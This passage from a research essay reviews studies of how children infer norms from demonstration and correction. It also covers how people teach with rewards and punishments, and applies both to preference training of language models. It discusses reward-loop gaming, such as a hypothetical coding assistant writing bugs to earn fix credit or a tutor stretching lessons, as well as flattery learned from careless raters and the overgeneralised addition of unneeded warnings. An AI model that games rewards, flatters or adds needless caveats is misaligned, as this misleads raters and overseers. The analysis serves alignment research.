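These results count against the theory of natural pedagogy, according to which children treat eye contact and their own name as signals that an adult is passing on general knowledge. A child who relied on such signals should have learned less from the stranger. Children can infer a norm without being taught, though teaching may still matter in other setups, and Butler et al. (2015) conclude that young children use teaching cues. An adult who recognises a strange object and knows at once what to do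 with it has probably learned this from somebody, and three-year-olds seem to notice that.

The children also objected in more than a quarter of the games in which the adult was plainly improvising. Schmidt and colleagues offer two explanations. Max had already made mistakes in the warm-up games, such as trying to push a ball through a hole with his nose, and this may have put the children on alert. Or children may be what the researchers called "promiscuous normativists", who assume by default that norms govern what adults do.

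*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) tested this default more directly. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy's *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (2023), three-year-olds in the experiment happened to see a stranger take junk out of a rubbish bag and do something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. The children copied the action and protested when somebody else later handled the junk differently. They inferred a norm unless the adult had marked the action as an accident.

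In Bayesian terms, children who infer a rule from a single action must have a strong prior that deliberate actions usually follow rules. Someone acting on a whim is about as likely to push a snail shell as someone following a rule about snail shells, so one push is hardly evidence for a rule. The prior is sensible for a three-year-old, because most of what adults do with cutlery, toothbrushes and door handles follows a shared pattern, and a child who waited for proof in each case would learn very slowly.

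Children also turn their own inventions into norms. In *Young children enforce self-created norms promiscuously*, Wolf, Iva and colleagues (2026) asked 128 five-year-olds and 64 three-year-olds to think of a way to play with a toy. A new puppet then played with it differently. The five-year-olds protested about as often when they had invented and played the game alone as when they had done both with others. Three-year-olds protested too, though less. Asking children to create a game with rules, rather than just find a way to play, made no difference.

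### Copying steps that serve no purpose

If children infer norms from deliberate actions, they should also copy actions that achieve nothing, and they do. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* describes the original experiment, in which three- and four-year-olds watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children copied even the steps that visibly did nothing to release the reward. In such experiments, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the steps they can see are irrelevant. Researchers call the children's habit over-imitation and have since found it in adults and in several cultures.

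One explanation is that children misunderstand how the box works. According to the "automatic coding" hypothesis, they register everything an adult does on purpose as causally necessary. In a milder version, children copy everything at first and drop the useless parts as they gain experience. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found high rates of over-imitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no contact with the person they copied. This fits a habit of copying everything better than it fits a wish to please somebody.

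The other explanation is that children know the step isn't needed to get the reward, but think it belongs to the activity, much as people clink glasses before they drink. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) describe how this could work. A child sees that only the second of two actions opens the box, but under some conditions treats both actions and the result as one larger conventional activity. To the child, someone who skips the first action still gets the reward but hasn't done the activity properly.

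These explanations lead to different predictions about what children will say. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) questioned five-year-olds about an unnecessary step they had seen. Most did not say it was needed to reach the goal, although most did say this of an equivalent step that was needed. The experiments of Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) also support the norm explanation over causal confusion. Schmidt and Rakoczy report that children protest when someone achieves the goal but leaves out the useless steps. Children would have little reason to protest if they saw the steps only as a means to the reward.

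Causal reasoning still plays some part. *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping 'over-imitation'* found that children between four and seven copied more when a box hid its mechanism than when the box was transparent. A child who can't see inside a box has good reason to repeat every step that came before it opened. Copying a step shows that a child has inferred a norm only if she can see that the step is useless.

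Children also don't seem to hold norms inferred from useless steps very firmly. Brandl and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Kenward in which three- to five-year-olds watched a puppet polish jewels. The children objected more when the puppet used a black marker instead of a cloth than when it left out a pointless knock on the jewel.

According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, children leave out a useless step when the point is to be efficient but copy it when the point is to do things the conventional way. In *Rational over-imitation* (2016), Keupp, Bancken and colleagues found that preschoolers were also more selective about copying useless actions when the actions had material costs.

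Children who recognise a norm may still not follow it if they would have to give up something they like. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, three-and-a-half-year-olds at a pretend tea party first chose the items they liked best. Someone else then endorsed different items, either as what the group always uses or as a personal favourite. The children switched more often when they heard about the group, whether an adult or another child told them, but even then they switched only 28% of the time.

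Over-imitation increases with age, so children don't simply drop useless steps as they learn more. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy irrelevant tool actions more faithfully than preschool children do. Adults understand boxes better than four-year-olds, so this is further evidence against the idea that causal confusion explains over-imitation. It also means that experience doesn't narrow every norm that people infer from an action. As people gain experience, they may get better at noticing when someone expects them to do something in a particular way.

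### In which situations, and for whom

Young children are eager to find rules, but they are also good at limiting a rule to its setting. In a second experiment, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello taught 24 three-year-olds a version of daxing played with building blocks. The players used one block as a die and, when it showed the right colour, put another block through a hole in a polystyrene wall. Max then came in and started building with the blocks. The children protested if he had said he was going to dax, but mostly left him alone if he had said he would rather build. Two-year-olds made the same distinction in a simpler game, but showed it only by giving orders.

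The context in this case was only the puppet's stated intention. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009), in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*, used location as the context instead. Familiar objects had their ordinary use in one place and a special function in a game in another. Max used them in the ordinary way in both places, which was a mistake only where the game was played. The researchers concluded that three-year-olds are sensitive to this difference, even when nobody tells them about it.

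In these experiments, children learn the rule together with the place or game it belongs to, so the context is easy to see. A model that gets a preference pair without a system prompt has no comparable marker, and neither does a child who sees her father take off his shoes in one house and has to guess whether the same rule applies in the next. The experiments show that three-year-olds can limit a rule to a context they have seen, but they don't show that children would work out the right context by themselves.

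Whether children enforce a norm can also depend on who breaks it. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello reported in 2012 that three-year-olds protested against moral violations, such as destroying somebody's property, regardless of who committed them, but enforced the rules of a game only on members of their own group. This is reasonable, because destroying property is harmful no matter who does it, while the rules of a game apply only to people who have agreed to play.

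Partington and colleagues got a rather different result with older children. They showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight an island where two groups of cartoon figures, the Hibbles and the Glerks, lived together. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. The researchers then pointed to four ribbon wearers, all from the same group, and said each time that this was against the rule. Participants judged whether wearing a ribbon was also against the rule for another member of that group, a member of the other group, and a visitor called Zorg.

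The group with the four violators made up 20% of the islanders for some participants and 80% for others. Some adults saw a group of 50% or 100% instead. By the size principle, the evidence for a narrow rule is much stronger when the violators come from the small group. The table gives the share of trials in which participants applied the rule to nobody outside the violators' group, and the share in which they applied it to everyone.

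| Size of the violators' group | Age | Rule for that group only | Rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5–6 | 8% | 62% |
| 20% | 7–8 | 33% | 24% |
| 20% | Adults | 54% | 24% |
| 80% | 5–6 | 15% | 58% |
| 80% | 7–8 | 18% | 55% |
| 80% | Adults | 43% | 44% |

In the remaining trials, participants extended the rule to either the other group or the visitor, but not both. The researchers excluded answers that fit none of these patterns (22% of the children's trials and 12% of the adults').

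Like adults, seven- and eight-year-olds inferred narrower rules when the violators came from the small group. Five- and six-year-olds did not take group size into account when judging individual figures, and mostly applied the rule to everyone. But when the researchers asked what the rule was, even the younger children's answers reflected the evidence to some degree. Among all the children who stated a recognisable rule, 45% limited it to one group when the violators came from the small group, compared with 31% when they came from the large one. The younger children may have noticed the pattern without using it to judge individual figures.

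The youngest children were even more likely than adults to infer that a rule applied to everyone. When the violators came from the small group, five- and six-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 66% of cases, seven- and eight-year-olds in 38%, and adults in 28%. The difference between the older children and the adults was not statistically significant, so most of the change seems to happen around the age of seven.

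Five-year-olds apply a ribbon rule to every group, while three-year-olds enforce a game rule only within their own. Several differences between the tasks may explain this. The three-year-olds belonged to one of the groups and had to decide whether to speak up, and a child can think that an outsider is playing wrongly without feeling that it's her place to say so. The participants in the island study belonged to neither group and only had to give a judgment.

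The form of the evidence may also matter. Partington and colleagues discuss experiments by Roberts and others, in which children hear that Hibbles eat red berries and Glerks eat purple ones. Most children between three and twelve then say that it is not okay for a Glerk to eat red berries. They turn a description of the group into a norm for that group. But describing each group with its own colour makes the boundary between them almost explicit. In the island study, nobody said that the other group could wear ribbons, so the children had to infer this from the fact that all the violators came from one group.

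Children may not apply norms broadly at first. Schmidt and Rakoczy cite research suggesting that children in their second year already understand that an agreement with another person about how to play a simple game is binding, but do not yet fully appreciate that norms apply to people in general. By age three they extend norms to third parties, and the evidence for broad inferences begins at that age.

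### What protest shows about belief in a norm

All the findings above about three-year-olds depend on interpreting their protests correctly. Brandl and colleagues argue that protest by itself doesn't establish that a child understands a norm. A child might object because Max has disobeyed the adult in charge. She might think he can't do the proper action and needs help. Or she might be confused, because Max says he will dax and then does something else.

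They tested the last possibility with a story that an experimenter acted out with toy figures. A father explained to his children how traffic lights work. One of the toy children then said, "I am going to cross the road," and crossed at green, crossed at red, or turned round and walked across the yard. Of 37 children between three and five who were tested, only five (14%) said anything when the toy child crossed at red, although nearly all of them could state the rule. When it walked across the yard instead of crossing the road as announced, 15 (41%) spoke up. Six of these used normative words, as in "Wrong! You have to cross the street!", even though nobody had broken a traffic rule.

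So children sometimes say "wrong" when a person merely fails to do what they announced. To check whether the story format had made the children passive, Brandl and colleagues also acted out the daxing game with toy figures for 32 children. Fifteen of them (47%) protested in normative terms, close to the researchers' estimate for the original study. This replicates the basic result with new children and materials, and shows that something other than the format caused the silence at the red light.

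But the mismatch between words and action can't explain all the protests. In the 2011 experiment, Max said "Now I have that" before acting, which did not commit him to any particular action. The children still objected about twice as often after a confident demonstration as after an improvised one. Brandl and colleagues acknowledge that the 2009 experiment with two locations did not rely on a mismatch either.

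Obedience to an adult is harder to rule out, because an adult demonstrated the action in nearly all of these studies. In the recent work on self-made rules by Wolf and colleagues, however, the children had thought up the way of playing themselves, so they were not enforcing an adult's instruction about how to play when they corrected the newcomer.

The wording of a protest is a poor guide to its meaning, because "You must do it like this" can be either a reproach or advice. Brandl and colleagues point to a 2013 study of Turkish two- and three-year-olds by Tunçgenç and others, in which the puppet was sometimes physically unable to do the right action, for example because its hands were tied together. The children offered more help in that case, but they used normative words no less than when the puppet was unwilling.

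Silence is even harder to interpret. *Neural computations in children's third-party interventions* reports on 46 children aged three to six who watched an adult do something morally wrong. Only 16 protested, but 17 of the 30 who stayed silent looked uneasy or angry. In the first daxing study, children who quickly corrected Max's clumsiness in the warm-up games also protested more later, so differences in how much children protest partly reflect how bold they are.

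Shyness and politeness lower protest rates in every condition, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the children believe in the norm. The difference between conditions in which the puppet does the same thing is more reliable evidence, because neither shyness nor politeness explains why children object to building when Max says he is daxing and not when he says he is building.

Most of the evidence on three-year-olds comes from German daycare centres, but the broadest comparison across cultures involves older children. Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, studied 376 children aged five to eight from eight small-scale and large-scale societies. Each child learned a rule for sorting objects and then watched another child play. In all eight societies, children intervened more often when the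 other child broke the rule than when the other child followed it. The other child was more likely to adopt the rule after being corrected.

Societies differed in how often children intervened and whether they used words, gestures or their hands. The researchers had expected less direct correction in small rural communities, where everyone knows each other and the threat of a bad reputation might be enough to make people follow the rules. But rural children protested at least as much as urban children, according to comments published by Medical Xpress (2021).

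These children had learned the sorting rule from the experimenters, so the study shows that enforcement is widespread, but not that children everywhere infer norms from watching a stranger. Other work suggests that children adopt local norms later. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* notes that differences between societies in how generously children share begin to grow at around seven to ten. Children in the island study started to use evidence about who a rule applies to at about the same age, though sharing is a different ability and the timing may be a coincidence.

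### The prediction: wide at first, then narrower

A learner like these children at first infers too many norms and makes them too broad. It treats what a competent person does on purpose as the right way to do the task, including steps that serve no purpose, and expects everyone to comply. It then narrows the norm when it sees that the same act is acceptable in another setting, when all the violations come from a small part of the population, or when compliance becomes burdensome.

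There is good evidence that children first apply norms broadly and that they respond to a clearly marked context. It is less certain that they narrow their norms over time. None of these experiments followed the same children as they revised a rule, so the evidence for narrowing comes from comparisons between conditions and between age groups. Over-imitation increases with age, which counts against this narrowing.

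If a model trained on preferences learns as these children did, a few rated answers would change its behaviour well beyond the cases the raters had in mind. After a few choices like the one about the South African president, it would add warnings even to questions whose answers never change. It would also pick up incidental features of the winning answers, such as their length, much as the children copied useless steps at the puzzle box. Counterexamples would correct this most easily if something in the prompt, such as a system prompt for a quiz, distinguished them from the original cases.

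The point about loss applies to models only with a qualification. A child who gives up her favourite cup notices the loss immediately, but a model loses nothing by adding an unnecessary warning during training unless raters or the reward model mark it down. Losses should therefore narrow a model's rule only to the extent that the scores reflect them.

The prediction would be wrong if a model changed its answers only on prompts that closely resemble the training examples, because it would not be applying the norm widely at first. It would also be wrong if the model kept adding warnings to arithmetic after many comparisons in which raters had preferred just the number, since children narrow the norm and the model would not be doing so.

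## Experiments with adults: reward and punishment read as messages

The children in the puzzle-box experiments learned mostly by watching. In preference training, a model learns from people's reactions to its own outputs, which is closer to a parent praising a child or an owner scolding a dog. Experiments with adults show how people give such reactions and how they expect a learner to interpret them.

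The simplest theory is that a scolding teaches the way a nettle sting does. It hurts, so the learner avoids whatever led to it. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues point out in *Social is special* (2017) that this theory has fallen short in several fields. Psychologists of the 1950s and 1960s tried to use conditioning to explain how children are socialized, and later turned to other explanations. Biologists expected animals to reward and punish each other often, but found few cases. Computer scientists let people train machines by reward, and the machines unlearned what they had mastered or picked up habits their trainers didn't notice.

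The theory also doesn't easily explain why people keep doing what they were rewarded for after the rewards stop. In one of the paper's examples, a mentor praises Allen for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but Allen keeps writing that way. Someone who wrote clearly only for praise would have stopped. Ho and colleagues argue that Allen took the praise as information about what good writing is.

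### Two learners

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes the two kinds of learner formally. Each learner takes an action a in a situation s, and the teacher responds with feedback f, a number between −1 and 1. A policy, written π, specifies an action for every situation.

The reward-maximizing learner treats feedback as something to collect. It values an action by the feedback that follows at once plus the feedback it can still obtain afterwards:

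Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

E is the expected value, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. In every situation the learner takes the action with the highest Q.

The action-signaling learner treats feedback as evidence about π*, the policy the teacher has in mind. After a history h of actions and reactions, it applies Bayes' rule:

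P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Each factor after the prior is the probability that a teacher who wanted π* would have reacted in that way. The learner then chooses the action most likely to be the right one, which is the action that maximizes

Σ P(a | π*, s) × P(π* | h)

The sum runs over all candidate policies, and P(a | π*, s) is 1 if the policy prescribes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Praise makes the learner think an action is more likely to be correct, but the learner doesn't value praise for its own sake.

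If the whole task is to press one of three levers, the two learners end up pressing the same one. They can behave differently when one action leads to another.

### A loop that pays

Fido's owner wants him to walk along a path to the house without trampling the flowerbeds. The garden is a three-by-three grid of tiles. Fido starts at the bottom left, the house is at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right are flowerbeds. The correct route is two tiles up, then two tiles right.

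Suppose the owner gives +1 for every step in the right direction, including a step out of the flowerbeds, and −1 for every wrong one. Going straight home earns 4 and ends the session. But on the last tile before the house, Fido can also turn down into the flowerbeds and walk back to the start.

| Step | Where it takes Fido | Feedback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Along the path | +1 | 1 |
| Up | Along the path | +1 | 2 |
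| Right | To the tile before the house | +1 | 3 |
| Down | Into the flowerbeds | −1 | 2 |
| Down | Further through the flowerbeds | −1 | 1 |
| Left | Out of the flowerbeds, back to the start | +1 | 2 |

One lap earns 2 and returns Fido to where he began. This is a positive reward cycle, a loop that brings a net reward without finishing the task. With γ at 0.9, walking straight home is worth 3.44 and circling forever is worth 4.09, so a reward-maximizing Fido never goes home. With γ at 0.5, later laps count for so little that going home is worth more than circling, 1.88 compared with 1.62.

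An action-signaling Fido learns the route from the same reactions. This garden has 2,592 possible policies. If the owner praises only correct steps, praise for the four steps to the house leaves only 72 policies, which differ only in what to do inside the flowerbeds.

An owner who thought of Fido as a reward maximizer could easily break the loop by rewarding him only for reaching the house or by punishing wrong steps more heavily. The lap contains four rewards and two punishments, so its total reward turns negative once each punishment is more than twice as large as each reward (ignoring delay). Whether people do this shows what kind of learner they have in mind.

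### How people train a dog

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to help train 24 virtual dogs. Each dog took a single step, and together the steps covered every possible move in the garden. Participants responded on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

For 36 of the 39 participants, the reactions to the six steps of the lap added up to a net reward. The average was +1.20 on a scale where a treat counts as 1. Most participants (92%) said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they did not assume that dogs are indifferent to a net reward. Only one person gave feedback that fitted a reward-maximizing learner.

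Most participants fell into two groups of equal size. One group praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-signaling account predicts. The other group praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could keep earning praise by pacing back and forth. Neither account predicts this. These people may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the destination later.

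Perhaps people think of praise as a message and a biscuit as a reward, and a scale that mixed the two confused them. The 2019 paper reports a version with 80 new participants, half of whom could use only words and half only physical reactions such as a rub or a shock. The feedback contained a positive cycle for 35 of the 40 people who used words and 36 of the 40 who used physical reactions.

Because people who react to isolated steps never see a loop develop, a second experiment had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. The dog followed a script and improved whatever they did. On the last day it walked the lap, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a net reward, with an average of +0.67.

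Ho and colleagues later gave 41 people a dog that performed perfectly for seven days before it walked the lap. The average fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. So people do reduce their praise as a dog improves, whereas a simple signal of "correct" would not fade in this way. But someone worried about loops would first stop rewarding the steps along the path, and the participants never did.

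### Teaching algorithms that really learn

The scripted dog could not exploit participants' rewards. In the last three experiments of the 2019 series, participants instead taught algorithms that learned as they were being taught. Each experiment had 180 participants, divided among six algorithms. Two were action-signaling learners, and the other four maximized rewards. These four worked either by trial and error or by planning ahead with a map of the garden, and their expectations about untried moves were either neutral or optimistic.

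The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. A teacher that rewarded arrival at the house and punished detours could train all six algorithms, while one that signalled whether each step was correct succeeded mainly with the action-signaling algorithms.

Human teachers got results like the second simulated teacher's. They taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but the action-signaling learners then reliably entered the house, while the reward maximizers often stayed on the path collecting praise. The pattern was the same whether or not the dogs sometimes moved at random, and when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet.

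The more capable reward maximizers were harder to teach. In all three experiments, people had less success teaching the algorithms that planned ahead than those that learned by trial and error. The weaker algorithms sometimes reached the house only because they had not found the loop.

Participants also didn't adapt, rewarding the steps along the path about as much whether or not a learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first of the three experiments, they rewarded the planners slightly more than the trial-and-error learners.

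People may create these loops by mistake rather than as a way to communicate. They may praise good steps out of habit without imagining how the learner interprets the praise, and Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by accident. The experiments can't fully separate the two explanations, though the same feedback worked well with learners who read it as a signal, which supports the communicative explanation. The distinction hardly matters for a machine that learns from people, because the feedback contains loops either way.

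A more serious gap is that these experiments show how people teach, but not how they learn. People give feedback suited to a learner who reads it as a message, but human learners may not read it that way. The 2019 paper discusses some older findings that suggest they do. In experiments by Meyer and others, people who believed a teacher already knew their ability took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. Praise for an easy success suggests the teacher expected little. A learner who only added up pleasant and unpleasant reactions could not draw this conclusion.

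### Punishments that do no harm

If punishment works by conveying a message, it should work without causing harm. Sarin, Ho and colleagues tested this in four experiments in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021). People expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to be as effective as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred it. They readily looked for the message in a punishment, and they expected the recipient to learn more when the message was easier to work out.

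The first result is hard to explain with an incentive theory, which predicts that a harmless punishment will change nothing. But the result concerns people's expectations about punishment, not whether harmless punishment actually changed anybody's behaviour.

Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguished the message a punisher sends from the one the recipient understands. They asked people to predict how someone would behave after a punishment directed either at the act or at the person. In some cases the recipient mistook one kind for the other. The predictions depended on which kind the recipient believed it was, and neither the punisher's intention nor what actually happened made up for a misunderstanding.

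Communication doesn't completely replace incentives. Ho and colleagues point out that a reward signals "correct" so easily only because it is pleasant. If the signals were arbitrary, a teacher could just as well use shocks for right answers and biscuits for wrong ones, but nobody would find that natural.

### Judging the act and the punisher together

If a librarian throws somebody out for humming, an onlooker may conclude that humming is a serious offence in this library, or that the librarian is a bully. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, propose that people draw conclusions about the act and the punisher at once, and that what they already believe about each affects what they conclude about the other.

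In their model, the observer imagines how an authority chooses a response p, which may be a harsh punishment, a mild one or none. The authority weighs the harm to the person punished, how well the response fits the offence, and its own costs or benefits. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of a response is

U(p) = α_target × U_target(p) + α_justice × U_justice(p) + α_self × U_self(p)

The weights α are the authority's motives. A negative α_target means that it wants to hurt the offender, for instance, and a high α_self means that it is selfish. How wrong the act was enters through U_justice, which is highest when the punishment is proportionate. The observer expects the authority to follow the same noisy-rational rule that the newcomer in Oldenburg and Tan's game assumed:

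P(p | wrongness, motives) ∝ exp(β × U(p))

Here β sets how consistently the authority picks the response with the highest value. The observer then reasons backwards from the response to its causes:

P(wrongness, motives | p) ∝ P(p | wrongness, motives) × P(wrongness, motives)

As a simplified example, suppose a librarian is either fair or spiteful. A fair librarian has an 80% chance of throwing someone out for humming if humming is seriously wrong there, and a 10% chance if it is harmless. A spiteful one has a 60% chance of doing so in either case. Ana trusts the librarian to be fair but has no idea whether humming is wrong there. Ben and Cleo know nothing about the librarian, but Ben is fairly sure that humming is wrong and Cleo is fairly sure that it is harmless. All three then watch the librarian throw out one person after another for humming.

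| Onlooker | Belief | At first | After one punishment | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Humming is wrong | 50% | 84% | 97% |
| Ana | The librarian is fair | 90% | 87% | 93% |
| Ben | Humming is wrong | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Ben | The librarian is fair | 50% | 55% | 74% |
| Cleo | Humming is wrong | 10% | 18% | 32% |
| Cleo | The librarian is fair | 50% | 22% | 24% |

Ana and Ben end up with similar estimates. Ben and Cleo start with the same opinion of the librarian but end up 50 percentage points apart, although they see the same events and both apply Bayes' rule correctly.

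Radkani and colleagues tested their model in three experiments with 1,254 American adults. They used invented societies so that participants' real opinions wouldn't affect their answers. For example, an authority catches somebody "daxing" and may take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". Participants judged the act and the authority's motives before they knew how the authority responded, and again for each possible response.

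In the first experiment, participants rated how wrong an act was on a seven-point scale. Those who had read that the authority cared about justice rated the act about 1.3 points more wrong if the authority punished it than if it did nothing. This difference was about 0.6 points smaller when the authority did not particularly care about justice. Participants who already knew that the act was wrong learned about the authority instead, and thought it much more just if it punished the act. Those who knew that the act was harmless thought the authority less just if it punished.

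*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani and Saxe, 2023) describes an earlier pilot with 100 people that found much the same. Participants were also more likely to answer that they didn't know how wrong the act was when the authority wasn't motivated by justice, because they had noticed that they could learn little from the punishment.

The second experiment varied whether the authority and the offender were allies or competitors. Participants learned more about an act when the authority punished an ally for it, because favouritism would have led the authority to spare the ally. The third varied what the authority stood to gain, and participants judged the authority less selfish when punishing left it worse off.

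The researchers fitted the model to the first experiment and used it unchanged to predict the other two. Its predictions of how participants changed their minds about wrongness correlated with the actual changes at 0.87. The better of two simple rules, based on how much the punishment hurt, reached 0.70. The model did less well on selfishness, at 0.65, and did not predict that participants would see any disproportionate response as more selfish.

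A fourth experiment, with 165 people, resembled the case of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Participants learned that an authority had harshly punished four people for the same act on four successive days. At the start, some participants believed the act was wrong, some believed it was harmless, and some didn't know but trusted the authority.

After the four punishments, people who had trusted the authority and people who had thought the act wrong differed by only 0.05 points on the act and 0.31 on the authority's concern for justice. Those who had started with opposite views of the act were still 2.00 points apart on it. The punishments had not convinced anyone that the act was right, but they had led these two opposing groups to disagree by 1.66 points about the authority, on which neither had held a firm opinion before.

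In MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025), Saxe applies the same reasoning to a toddler sent to timeout for biting a sibling. A toddler who thought biting was reasonable during the squabble may conclude that the parent is unfair and learn nothing about biting. The experiments tested only adults who read about strangers and reported their beliefs. People who are punished themselves have more at stake and may reason less impartially.

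### Does a reward model already infer intent?

Preference training looks like the reward-maximizing learner, but there is a good objection to classifying it that way, because fitting the reward model arguably already involves reading choices as messages. Fitting is a kind of inference in which each choice is noisy evidence of a hidden score. The Bradley–Terry formula even has the same exponential form as the rule that observers in Radkani's model expect an authority to follow when choosing.

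In Radkani's model, an observer explains a punishment by both the act and the punisher's motives. A standard reward model estimates only a score, so anything that influenced the rater's choice affects that score. If raters choose an answer because it flatters them, the reward model learns to score it higher.

The inference also stops too early, when the reward model is finished. From then on, the language model maximizes the reward model's scores much as Fido maximizes biscuits, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits this. If that penalty is weak, even a small error in the scores can change the language model's answers a great deal. An action-signaling learner would keep inferring which answer the raters probably wanted, and would treat a high score only as evidence of that.

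A reward model built from a large language model encodes a good deal of information about people, so it may well recognize flattery. But the training objective doesn't train it to score flattery lower, and if raters reward flattery, it learns to score flattery higher.

Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Ho and colleagues mention work by Griffith and others (2013) and Loftin and others (2014) in which people found machines easier to teach when the machines interpreted feedback as signals. Those machines were much simpler than a language model, and none of these experiments tested a reward model trained on people's choices, so the case against the objection rests mainly on the formulas.

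### Predictions for preference training

An optimizer that takes human feedback at face value should find rewarded behaviour that the teacher did not intend, and a stronger optimizer should find more of it. The second prediction is more informative because, if the errors in people's feedback were random, a better learner would average them out and get closer to what people wanted. In the dog experiments, the better planners ended up further from what people wanted.

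The form the unintended behaviour takes should depend on what people rate. A rater who compares two finished answers is in effect judging each one as a single action, so a literal loop can't arise within one answer. The unintended behaviour would instead be some feature that raters prefer, such as the flattery ChatGPT became known for in 2025.

Loops become possible when a model earns credit at several points in one task. A coding assistant that scored a point for every bug it fixed would gain by writing bugs first, as Fido gains by entering the flowerbeds so that he can leave them. If students rated an AI tutor after every message, it would gain by stretching out the lesson. Developers could avoid this by scoring only the finished work, but then the model would get less guidance along the way. Having the learner maximize only its next reward also prevents loops, though Ho and colleagues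 note that this stops it from generalizing usefully to later actions.

People tend to praise a learner less as the learner improves, which could cause another problem. A learner that takes rewards at face value, and receives 0.9 for a correct step in the first week and 0.4 in the second, could conclude that the step has become less valuable, when the teacher only thinks it no longer needs praise. Comparisons between two answers largely avoid this, because they record which answer is better rather than how pleased the rater is.

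The other prediction is that a learner that cannot tell who is correcting it, or why, cannot discount bad correction. Suppose careful raters prefer an honest answer to a flattering one 80% of the time, while careless raters always prefer the flattering one. If 30% of the raters are careless, the honest answer wins 56% of all comparisons, and its Bradley–Terry score is 0.24 points higher than the flattering answer's, compared with 1.39 points higher if all the raters were careful. If 40% are careless, the honest answer wins only 48%, and training favours flattery.

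More comparisons from the same mixture would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong score. Labeling the comparisons by rater, even anonymously, would help because raters who always choose flattery would then stand out. A person in the same position would probably start to wonder about the motives of anyone who kept rewarding flattery, as Radkani's participants did with authorities that punished harmless acts.

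But the ability to discount correction can also keep a learner from fixing a mistake. If Cleo is wrong about humming, a fair librarian would have great difficulty teaching her so, because each punishment lowers her opinion of the librarian or leaves it low. A model that judged its raters' motives could dismiss good corrections in the same way whenever they contradicted something it had already learned. The standard reward model can't discount corrections like this. It learns from careful and careless raters alike, and the result depends on how many there are of each.

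## Studies of children under inconsistent correction

Ana, Ben and Cleo watched a librarian who threw people out every time they hummed. Children are rarely corrected that consistently. A father may forbid jumping on the sofa on Monday and laugh about it on Saturday, and the child still has to work out the rule.

### What correction looks like at home

For *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) filmed 26 families in the western United States when the child was about 14, 19 and 24 months old, for two and a half hours each time. On 1,861 occasions, or about ten times an hour, a mother tried to stop the child or criticized something the child had done. Dahl sorted these occasions by whether the child's behavior harmed somebody else (hitting or biting), endangered the child (climbing on furniture), or mostly made work for the parents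 (spilling food).

| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all corrections | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Direct orders, as a share of all commands | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child obeyed at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Mothers were firmest about harm to others, even though coders rated the possible injuries as more serious in the situations that endangered the child. A toddler who paid attention to firmness could therefore learn that hitting is a different kind of offence from climbing, even without understanding the explanation. The toddlers obeyed most readily when they had hurt somebody, even when their mothers used no physical force. They may have noticed the difference, but it is also easier to stop hitting than to give up a climb halfway.

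The mother's tone is another clue. *Mothers' Orientations to Infants' Moral, Prudential, and Pragmatic Transgressions* (Dahl, 2014) summarizes a 2013 study in which Dahl and Campos interviewed 60 mothers. The mothers reported the most anger about harm to others and the most fear about danger to the child. Recordings of mothers' voices showed much the same pattern. Their voices were stern about harm, fearful about danger, and loving or playful about inconvenience.

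From about the age of three, children make a similar distinction. Smetana (2012) separates moral rules, which concern other people's welfare, justice and rights, from conventional rules, the arbitrary norms that organize social life. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds think that hitting is wrong even if a teacher permits it, but that calling a teacher by her first name is fine if she agrees. Mothers' explanations could help children tell the two kinds of rule apart, since Smetana, Kochanska and Chuang found that mothers of toddlers justify rules about treating other people in moral terms and justify safety rules by pointing to the danger.

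The mothers in Dahl's study gave a reason for 41% of their corrections, about equally often for all three types of transgression. Most of the identifiable reasons described a consequence, such as pain to a sister or a mess on the floor. Only 11% to 17% of the explained corrections, or roughly one in 20 of all corrections, included a general rule like "We don't run in the stairs". Toddlers therefore had to infer the scope of most rules, even in these families, where most parents had a college degree.

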